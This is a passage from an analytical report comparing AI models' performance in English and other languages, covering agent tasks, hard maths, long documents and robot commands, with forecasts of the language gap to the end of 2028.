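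Post-training tends to undo some of this learning, especially in low-resource languages. Chen and Jumelet calculated the share of above-chance accuracy that each model lost. Accuracy in Hebrew fell from 92.2% to 84.3% in the largest Gemma 3 model, a loss of 7.9 of the 42.2 points above chance, or 19%. The table gives the average percentage loss by amount of text.

| Tokens in Common Crawl | 1 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
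|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 23.4 | 7.1 |
| 1 to 100 billion | 33.6 | 9.3 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 36.9 | 16.1 |
| Up to 10 million | 35.9 | 20.6 |

Larger models lost less in every group, but the improvement was smallest for the languages with the least text. The figures for that group are rough, since some of its languages have only a few dozen test sentences, and several, such as Gothic and Hittite, have no native speakers.

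Across model families, the loss depended little on size. Tiny Aya, with 3.35 billion parameters, lost 1.4% of its above-chance accuracy, while Gemma 4, with 31 billion, lost 30.9%. Developers don't publish enough about their post-training to show why. Part of Gemma 4's loss may come from how it was tested, because Chen and Jumelet placed the test sentences inside a chat format when scoring post-trained models. When they asked Gemma 4 which sentence was correct, it got 82% right, versus 76% when they compared the sentences' probabilities.

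## Do the newest abilities reopen the gap?

Romanou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 answers general exam questions about as well in other languages as in English. The same model does clearly worse in other languages when it has to work through a task on a simulated phone. Supporters of the divergence view predict such a gap for each ability that developers build mostly in English. For that prediction to hold in the long run, the gap on new tasks would also have to persist as models improve, and there is much less evidence about that.

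### Agents on a simulated phone

An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, planning the steps and using other programs as tools. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, took an English test of agents called GAIA2 and translated it into Mandarin, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. The work comes from Meta. Each language has 640 tasks, set on a phone with email, a calendar, contacts and other apps. In one, the agent has to save 13 apartments, work out their average price and email it to a broker. The tasks are divided equally among four abilities:

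- search, or finding information across the apps
- execution, or making the right changes in the right order
- adaptability, or adjusting when something changes midway
- ambiguity, or noticing that a request is unclear and asking about it

Software compares every change the agent makes, such as an email sent or a contact deleted, with a reference list. A language model judges any free text. The agent gets three attempts and passes if any of them succeeds. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed, with odds ratios calculated from the published scores.

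| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 | 1.5 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 63.3 | 51.4 | 11.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 (27 billion) | 62.2 | 50.2 | 12.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 (35 billion) | 56.6 | 38.2 | 18.4 | 2.1 |

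Every agent did worse outside English, although none of the ten languages is short of text by the standards of Yoruba or Quechua. Scores were lowest in Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, and a shortage of text can't explain the low scores in Japanese and Chinese. Part of the cause is that agents searched for a name in one script, such as Chinese characters, when the app had stored it in Latin letters. Sometimes an agent had noticed both forms and still tried only one. Caciolai and colleagues estimate that this error lowered Claude's scores by about 2 points in these three languages.

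Part of the gap comes from errors in translation and marking. The tasks were machine-translated, and nobody corrected the full set by hand. In Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, a request for events whose "titles" begin with a certain word became a request about job titles, so the agent found nothing. Caciolai and colleagues had a model sort Claude's failures by cause, and human reviewers agreed with 91% of a sample of its classifications. About 55% of the gap came from the agent's own mistakes, 35% from translation and 10% from faulty marking. If those shares apply to Claude's 9.1-point gap, the agent's own mistakes account for about 5 points.

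Some translation faults would also confuse a human assistant. One task asks the agent to delete "my contact from the US" when the phone has two US contacts. In English, the agent can tell from the singular that something is wrong, so it asks which one to delete. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian don't have to mark the plural, and in those languages Claude deleted both.

Among the real mistakes, errors with numbers or fixed options were no more common than in English. Agents more often made the wrong number of changes or wrote a final reply that the judge rejected. However, the rule for counting changes is strict and sometimes failed an agent that had corrected its own mistake and reached the right result. Claude, GPT-5.4 and Kimi also spent a larger share of their actions looking things up and a smaller share making changes. These results fit the convergence view's expectation that calculation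 transfers better than writing, but they also suggest that agents are less sure what the user wants.

### Does the gap grow with the model?

Scaling laws can't predict whether a larger model will be a better agent in Hindi. Caciolai and colleagues tested this on four sizes of Qwen 3.5, this time scoring single attempts. Three of the four use only some of their parameters for each token, so running them takes less compute. The table lists the models in order of score, and its last two columns are calculated from the published results.

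| Parameters (used per token) | English | Ten other languages | Gap in points | Other languages as % of English | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion (3 billion) | 17.8 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 55 | 2.0 |
| 122 billion (10 billion) | 19.7 | 12.2 | 7.5 | 62 | 1.8 |
| 27 billion (all) | 27.5 | 17.1 | 10.4 | 62 | 1.8 |
| 397 billion (17 billion) | 31.6 | 18.8 | 12.7 | 60 | 2.0 |

Caciolai and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. It does widen in points, but the English score nearly doubled over the same range, and a shortfall of roughly 40% is more points when the English score is higher. As a share of the English score, the other languages rose from 55% to 60%, and the odds ratio ended where it began. The ratio of error rates did rise, from 1.10 to 1.19, but that ratio has to stay close to 1 when most attempts fail in every language.

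Translation faults widen the gap in points in the same mechanical way. About 7% of the tasks that Claude reliably solved in English became unsolvable in translation. A similar loss would lower the weakest Qwen model's score by about 1 point and the strongest's by about 2. That difference would account for about 1 of the 4.6 points of widening.

On average, scale appears to have neither widened nor closed the gap. That still counts against the convergence view, which holds that larger models transfer more. The trend also differed between languages. Hindi rose from 17% of the English score with the weakest model to 29% with the strongest, while Indonesian fell from 83% to 68%.

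Four models of one family are too few to generalise much from, and their scores don't rise consistently with size. The 27-billion-parameter model beat one more than four times as large. The researchers also ran the models at a low reasoning setting, though this probably matters less than one might expect. When they reran the largest model at a high setting, its score for each ability changed by no more than about two points and, if anything, fell slightly. When they compared two high settings for Claude in Italian, Japanese and Turkish, the average gap fell only from 9.2 to 7.8 points with more reasoning.

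A bigger limitation is that these agents are weak, and even the largest failed two-thirds of the English tasks. Better agents may lose proportionally less in other languages. On the main test, which counts a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeds, Claude kept 89% of its English score in the other languages, while the 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.6 kept 67%.

The gap may also have narrowed between generations, relative to English scores. On single attempts, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.6 scored roughly 75% as high in the other languages as in English, compared with 62% for the Qwen 3.5 model of the same size. The gap in points was about the same in both generations. The comparison is rough because the two sets of scores seem to treat crashed runs differently.

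### Small losses add up over a long task

An agent can do slightly worse at each step and much worse overall. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time in English and 97% of the time in another language. On a single question, few users would notice. If a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, the chances of success are:

- English: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%
- the other language: 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

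A 2-point gap has become a 28-point gap.

The same arithmetic shows how the gap could reopen while models improve in every language. If a new model makes half as many mistakes in both languages, it finishes the 20-step task 90% of the time in English and 74% in the other language, and the gap falls to about 17 points. But people then give agents longer tasks, and at 40 steps the success rates are back to 82% and 55%. As long as task length grows as fast as errors shrink, the gap on the newest tasks stays the same size, even though older tasks get easier in both languages.

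The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never recovers from them. Real agents can notice and fix errors, so the formula overstates the damage. But an agent that misreads the request at the start will fail however well it does the rest. The Claude results suggest that lost reliability is a large part of the problem. The gap was 9.1 points when one success in three attempts was enough, 14.0 points on a single attempt and 17.5 points when all three had to succeed. Claude's single-attempt scores were about 71% in English and 57% elsewhere. If the tasks took 20 steps each, a difference of one point per step (98.3% against 97.3%) would produce that gap.

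This matters because few users run an agent three times and pick the best result. Someone who asks an agent in Turkish to reschedule a meeting gets one attempt, and can't take back a wrong email.

### Hard mathematics

According to an archived leaderboard from the testing company Vals AI, the leading models of 2025 score around 92–94% on MGSM's school word problems, so only a harder test can show whether a gap remains on difficult problems.

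*PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) translates 500 math problems, from school level to olympiad level, into 18 underrepresented languages, including Hindi, Amharic, Tatar and Lower Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany with about 7,000 speakers. Native speakers with degrees in mathematics or computer science corrected the machine translations. The score gives the four difficulty levels weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, from easiest to hardest.

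Across 27 models, scores averaged 2.15 points lower in these languages than in four high-resource ones. The gap ranged from 0.67 points in Greek and Polish to 4.86 in Amharic and Chuvash, a Turkic language of Russia. Languages with more data tended to rank higher (rank correlation 0.65).

The gap was only two points, but scores were too low for a large gap to appear. Even GPT-5.4 averaged only about 16 out of 100 in both groups of languages. Hämmerl and colleagues allowed each answer just 2,000 tokens, and models often ran out before they finished. The limit may also have lowered scores in Amharic more than in Greek, since Amharic text takes up many more tokens. The results show that a gap exists on hard maths, but they are a poor guide to its size.

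GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 performed much more consistently across languages than the smaller open models, a sign that the gap may be narrowing. Without scores for earlier models from the same developers, though, we can't tell whether this is a trend.

One possible remedy is to have the model reason in English whatever the language of the question. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) compares this with reasoning in the question's own language, using open models such as Qwen3 32B. The researchers steered the language of reasoning by instructing the model and supplying the first few words of its reasoning. They tested the models on MGSM and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 expert-level science questions, which they had translated into Danish and five Indian languages.

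The models usually answered more questions correctly when they reasoned in English. The advantage of English was larger for languages with less text. It was also much larger on the harder science questions than on school maths, as the divergence view predicts. The models checked their work, backtracked and broke problems into parts more often in English. Their ability to work through a hard problem had not fully transferred to Telugu or Malayalam.

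Proponents of convergence reply that a model should reason in whatever language it reasons in best, which works up to a point. Saji and colleagues used another model to look for wrong answers caused by misunderstanding the question in translation. On MGSM, these made up 77% of the errors in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. On the science questions, the figures ranged from 44% to 33%, presumably because the science itself caused more of the mistakes. Reasoning in English therefore removes much of the gap in reasoning but leaves the gap in understanding. A pupil who asks for help in Telugu may also be unable to read the model's working.

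Telling a model to reason in English may no longer help much. Hämmerl and colleagues tried this, and also tried translating the problems back into a high-resource language, but most models improved little. Many of them were already switching to English on their own.

### Long documents

Models can now read a whole book at once, and developers extend this ability with extra training on long texts. In *One ruler to measure them all*, Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this in 26 languages. In most of their seven tasks, they hid one or more sentences in a book, such as one giving a "magic number" for a certain word, and asked the model to find them. In the others, they asked for the most frequent words in a long list. The texts ran from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

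Models scored 11 points higher in the five languages with the largest Wikipedias than in the five with the smallest when the input was 8,000 tokens long, and 34 points higher when it was 128,000. They can find a sentence in a few pages of Swahili but miss it in a book. Kim and colleagues suspect that developers use little text in low-resource languages when they train models to handle long inputs. If so, this is a direct case of a new ability reopening the gap.

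Individual languages follow the pattern less closely. On the longer texts, Polish came first with 88%, English was sixth with 83.9% and Chinese was fourth from the bottom with 62.1%. But all four languages that the study classed as low-resource (Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil) were among the bottom six.

Tamil users can also reach the lengths at which models start to fail with much shorter documents than English users can, because Tamil text can take more tokens. The count depends on the tokenizer, and the same Tamil document came to 42,124 tokens on Gemini's and 103,990 on Qwen's.

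The gap was smaller in larger models, but all the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, so today's frontier models may do much better. Newer evidence suggests this but is not conclusive. *LongBench Pro*, a 2026 test of models on long documents in Chinese and English, also found that the difference between languages shrinks as models grow and improve, though both languages are high-resource. *MGAL* (2026), which tested models such as GPT-5 and Grok-4, found that large open models matched closed ones in higher-resource languages but trailed them in lower-resource ones.

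### Robots that follow written commands

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a command, such as "turn on the stove", and produces a robot's movements. Developers start with a model that already handles text and images and train it further on recordings of robots, nearly always with English commands. In *Beyond English*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model can still understand other languages after this training. They machine-translated written commands into Chinese, French, Russian and Arabic and ran the robots in simulation. They did not test speech, which would add its own errors.

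The clearest results come from tasks in which the scene looks almost the same every time, so the robot can only know what to do from the command. OpenVLA-OFT, built on a mostly English model, lost 89 points in all four non-English languages. It lost the same amount with no command at all, which means it had learned nothing usable about those languages. Systems built on Alibaba's multilingual Qwen models did much better in Chinese, but usually not in the other three.

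A newer base model reduced the loss in Chinese but not in French or Russian. Averaged over four ways of turning the model's output into movement, the loss in Chinese fell from 21 points with Qwen2.5-VL to 14 with its successor, Qwen3-VL. The loss rose from about 40 points to 46 in French and from 47 to 52 in Russian, and it stayed above 50 in Arabic. None of the four is a low-resource language. A model that is multilingual as a chatbot can lose most of that ability when its developers train a new skill only in English.

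But the loss was easy to repair. Chen and colleagues added 50,000 questions about pictures, translated into the four languages, to the training data. They also added a penalty during training that pushes the model's internal states for the same sentence in different languages closer together. The robot recordings stayed in English. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by a robot system built on Qwen3-VL.

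| Language of command | Ordinary training | With translated questions and aligned states |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Chinese | 89.1 | 90.6 |
| French | 62.3 | 89.5 |
| Russian | 56.5 | 85.5 |
| Arabic | 59.3 | 90.8 |

Most of the gap disappeared without hurting performance in English. The robot never saw a movement paired with a French command, so the skill itself had transferred, and only the link between French words and the states that drive the movements was missing. This is close to what the convergence view predicts, except that somebody had to notice the gap and train against it. The repair also relied on a base model that already knew French and Arabic and on machine translation good enough to supply the questions. Neither is available for a language like Fijian, and the study included no such language.

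## What the trends imply for the next few years

Chen and colleagues closed most of the robots' language gap once they noticed it, but nobody knows which gaps developers will notice next. A forecast therefore has to start from how fast earlier gaps closed. The two records long enough for this, Anthropic's Yoruba scores and Burkert and colleagues' translation scores, imply very different speeds.

### How long Yoruba took to catch up

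In October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 90.1% of MMLU questions correctly in English and 58.5% in Yoruba. For Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic reports the Yoruba score only as 98.5% of the English score. It doesn't give the English score, so that has to be estimated.

The nearest absolute figure is for Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026. Its system card reports an average of 93.2% across the 42 languages of Global-MMLU. Fable 5.2's 15 published languages average about 99.5% of its English score. At the same ratio, Mythos 5 would score about 93.7% in English. Its true English score is probably slightly higher, because the other 27 languages include weaker ones such as Igbo and Chichewa. A fair guess for Fable 5.2's English score is 94%, with a range of 92% to 95%.

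The table compares the gap at both dates. It also shows Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, with an assumed English score of 92% for the 2026 version.

| Model | English | Yoruba | Difference in points | Ratio of error rates | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 90.1 | 58.5 | 31.6 | 4.2 | 1.87 |
| Fable 5.2, if English is 92% | 92.0 | 90.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.17 |
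| Fable 5.2, if English is 94% | 94.0 | 92.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| Fable 5.2, if English is 95% | 95.0 | 93.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.27 |
| Haiku 3.5 (2024) | 81.5 | 37.6 | 43.9 | 3.4 | 1.99 |
| Haiku 5.5 (2026), if English is 92% | 92.0 | 80.0 | 12.0 | 2.5 | 1.05 |

Under all three assumptions, Fable 5.2 does better in Yoruba than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in English, so Yoruba reached the English level of October 2024 within 25 months. It was well below that level in May 2025, when Claude Opus 4's Yoruba score was only 78.9% of its English score. Yoruba usually has the lowest score of the languages tested, so it was probably still below that level in February 2026, when the best of six leading models scored 91.8% on the multilingual test as a whole. The lag is therefore roughly 16 to 25 months, though it could be longer if a model before Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached 90.1% in English.

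Cheaper models still do worse in Yoruba than in English. Assuming a generous English score of 95%, Sonnet 5.5 would score 89% in Yoruba and Haiku 5.5 would score 83%. Haiku 5.5 now does about as well in Yoruba as its 2024 predecessor did in English.

### Why a straight line misleads

Claude's score in Yoruba rose from 64.9% to 98.5% of its English score in 25 months, or about 1.3 percentage points a month. A straight line through those two points would reach 100% in December 2026 and 132% at the end of 2028, which would mean that Claude knew far more in Yoruba than in English.

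A curve that can't cross zero looks more sensible. The log-odds difference halved about every eight months, and at that rate it would be 0.03 by the end of 2028. With an English score of 94%, that is a difference of about 0.15 points, which is too small for any current test to check and far less than the 1.7% of questions that Anthropic may exclude from any one score.

Both calculations also treat the two scores as if they came from the same test, but Anthropic changed the test between them. Part of the Yoruba gain probably came from letting the newer model reason for as long as it chose. Reasoning may keep improving, but the gain from introducing it happens only once.

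Yoruba is unusually well studied. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish Yoruba scores, which gives them a reason to improve their models' Yoruba that they don't have for Mossi or Bhojpuri. Mythos 5 could also be weak in some languages despite its high average. If it scored 94.5% in 36 of the 42 languages, it could average only about 85% in the other six and still average 93.2% overall.

Finally, the trend in Claude's scores is a poor guide to other companies' models. When Mistral's and NVIDIA's 2026 models translated text into Tigrinya and back, almost none of the original remained.

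### What the translation trend supports

The translation scores cover 13 developers, so they don't rely on one company. In the 25 months to June 2026, the fitted average rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for the ten low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for the high-resource ones.

If both linear trends continue, a typical new model at the end of 2028 will score about 0.72 in the low-resource languages and 0.88 in the high-resource ones. The gap would be 0.16, about half its current size, and would close in 2031. Extending the trends in log-odds instead gives almost the same figures for 2028. If low-resource progress runs at half its past speed, the low-resource score in 2028 would be 0.62, and at 1.5 times its past speed it would be 0.83.

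The best models are ahead of this average but have less room to improve. The best low-resource average so far is 0.74. At least four of the ten languages use one pronoun for "he" and "she", as Finnish does, and no model has scored above 0.78 in Finnish. If those four stay at or below 0.78 and the other six can reach 0.89, the average can't go much above 0.85.

Recent releases also hint at a slowdown. In Burkert and colleagues' results, the score across all 29 languages rose from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 0.82 for GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting (March 2026). GPT-5.5 (April) also scored 0.82, and Claude Fable 5 (June) scored 0.81. Three months is too short to establish a plateau, but forecasts shouldn't rely on another jump like the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

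The translation scores suggest that a typical new model will score about 0.6 to 0.8 in low-resource languages at the end of 2028, and the best one 0.75 to 0.85. On the central trend, a typical model would not reach 0.82 in these languages until early 2030, almost six years after models reached it in high-resource ones. The lag for Yoruba was at most about two years. Much of the difference arises because the Yoruba figure is for a leading company's best model answering multiple-choice questions, while the translation figure is for an average model writing in languages like Fijian.

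Even this trend covers only the better-supported low-resource languages. Burkert and colleagues included a language only if it had a widely accepted written standard, settled spelling and an authority that codifies its grammar. They left out Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two writing systems. Fijian and Dzongkha have little text, but both are national languages. Thousands of other languages have no official status, standard spelling or schoolbooks.

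### How earlier AI forecasts fared

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts with actual results on several benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. But forecasters expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and models reached 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

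The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had a similar result. AI experts underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, underestimated it by more.

The language gap depends on scores in both English and the other language, so past underestimates of AI progress don't translate directly into a forecast of the gap. If models improve faster than people expect, they will max out today's translated tests sooner in every language, and the gap on those tests will close sooner. But developers will also give models longer and harder tasks sooner, and English has led on those tasks. Past underestimates are therefore a reason to raise the odds that the gap will close on knowledge tests, but not on agent tasks.

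### Forecasts to the end of 2028

The forecasts cover three groups of languages:

- **Substantial web text:** languages with at least 0.03% of Common Crawl, or about 600,000 pages. Icelandic, at 0.038%, just qualifies.
- **Millions of speakers, little text:** languages below that line with at least a million speakers, such as Tagalog, Kinyarwanda and Tigrinya.
- **The remaining thousands:** languages with little text and fewer than a million speakers.

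The gap counts as closed if the best public model scores at least 95% as high in the group's middle-ranked language as in English, with one attempt per task. For agents, the test must use tasks that are new in 2028, since today's tasks will be easy by then. For local knowledge, the comparison is with English questions about an English-speaking country, so that a model can't pass by scoring equally badly on the same local questions in both languages.

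The probabilities are judgements based on the evidence so far, not the output of a formula.

| Languages | Task | Convergence view | Divergence view | Conditional view | Probability that the gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial web text | Translated knowledge tests | Closed | Closed, but only on old tests | Closed | 97% |
| Substantial web text | Writing and local knowledge | Closes, local knowledge last | Narrows but stays open | Closes in rich markets | 50% |
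| Substantial web text | Long agent tasks | Closes as models grow | Reopens with each new ability | Closes where developers test for it | 40% |
| Millions of speakers, little text | Translated knowledge tests | Closes | Narrows | Closes where someone pays for data | 65% |
| Millions of speakers, little text | Writing and local knowledge | Narrows slowly | Stays wide | Closes for a minority | 15% |
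| Millions of speakers, little text | Long agent tasks | Narrows after a few years | Widens | Stays open for most | 10% |
| Remaining thousands | Translated knowledge tests | Narrows through translation and related languages | Stays wide | Stays wide | 5% |
| Remaining thousands | Writing and local knowledge | Stays wide | Stays wide | Stays wide | 2% |
| Remaining thousands | Long agent tasks | Narrows through translation | Widens | Stays wide | 2% |

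For languages with substantial web text, the best models have already closed the gap with English on translated knowledge tests, and the remaining 3% mostly allows for a change in the tests. Models also write nearly as well in many of these languages as in English. Local knowledge is the main obstacle, because models still do much worse on subjects that only local sources cover.

The forecast for agents is the least certain in the table. On single attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 80% as high in ten well-documented languages as in English. If only 55% of that gap came from the agent's own mistakes, as Caciolai and colleagues estimated for Claude's failures, the figure would be nearer 89% after correcting for the rest. To reach 95%, developers would have to halve the remaining gap while also giving agents longer tasks, on which small losses add up. The quick repair of the robots shows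 that this is possible, but the agents' gap did not clearly shrink with model size, so halving it will probably take deliberate work.

Among languages with millions of speakers but little text, Swahili and Yoruba have already passed the 95% mark on knowledge tests, but the median language has had far less attention from developers. On round-trip translation, the model with the best average for low-resource languages scores about 83% as high on them as it does on high-resource languages. Two more years at close to the recent pace would probably be enough for multiple-choice questions, which only require a model to understand the text.

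Writing takes longer, because models understand these languages better than they write them. To learn local knowledge, models need text that in many cases nobody has collected yet. The Gates Foundation's coalition could change this, but its goal is set for 2031, and most of its data will arrive too late for models released in 2028. A few languages, perhaps including Swahili and Hausa, could still catch up. The agent forecast is lower because an agent has to understand a request exactly and then write to other people in the same language.

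Most of the remaining thousands of languages don't have the roughly 5 million words that current methods need. Translation into English and back could help some speakers, but Meta's system translates well from only about 130 languages. That number will probably be between 150 and 300 by the end of 2028, which would still leave out nearly all of this group. The small probabilities for these languages mostly reflect the chance that researchers find a way for models to learn a language from a grammar, a dictionary and a few thousand sentences, which can't be ruled out given how often forecasters have underestimated AI.

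These forecasts are all for the best model available. Cheaper models will lag behind it, probably by about a year and a half on knowledge tests, judging by Haiku's record in Yoruba.

### Observations that would change the forecast

The three views differ most on languages with millions of speakers and on long agent tasks, so results in those areas would be the most informative. The table lists what to look for and when.

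| By | What to check | Would raise the odds | Would lower the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | Average translation score of new models in the ten low-resource languages (0.51 in June 2026) | 0.62 or more | 0.55 or less |
| September 2027 | The Gates Foundation's coalition | Names its languages and publishes baseline scores | Publishes neither |
| December 2027 | Yoruba score of Anthropic's cheapest model, as a share of English (87% now) | 95% or more | Below 90% |
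| December 2027 | Tigrinya translation by new Mistral and NVIDIA models (below 0.1 now) | Above 0.5 | Below 0.2 |
| December 2027 | Single-attempt agent scores in well-documented languages, on new and longer tasks, as a share of English (about 80% now) | 90% or more | 80% or less |
| June 2028 | Native speakers' ratings of text in a language with under a million words of training data | Most of it is usable | No such result |

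The agent result would change the forecasts most. If it reaches 90% on longer tasks, the forecast for languages with substantial web text would rise from 40% to about 60%. If it stays at 80%, that forecast would fall to about 20%. If the coalition publishes its languages and baselines on time, the chance of closing the writing gap in larger low-resource languages would rise from 15% to perhaps 25%. Otherwise it would fall to about 10%.

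The Tigrinya scores would help separate the convergence view from the conditional one. If models from developers that did badly in 2026 improve sharply without any announced effort, transfer matters more than the evidence now suggests. If only the companies that invest in low-resource languages improve, the conditional view gains support. Outsiders could tell the two apart with confidence only if developers disclosed more about their training data.

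The outlook for the remaining thousands of languages would change most if a model produced usable text in a language with under a million words of available text. That would raise their odds on translated knowledge tests from 5% to perhaps 20%, because a shortage of text would no longer rule them out. A single success in a language closely related to a well-documented one would matter much less.

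Readers will need to interpret the translation trend carefully. Burkert and colleagues reuse the same private test sentences, and some developers don't guarantee that they won't train on the sentences they receive. The tested models never see the reference meanings that the judges use, which limits how much such training could inflate scores. The models that judge the translations will also change as companies retire them. Burkert and colleagues plan to rescore the stored translations with each new panel of judges, or to measure the difference on a sample, so only scores from the same panel, or scores adjusted for the change, will show whether the gap has changed.
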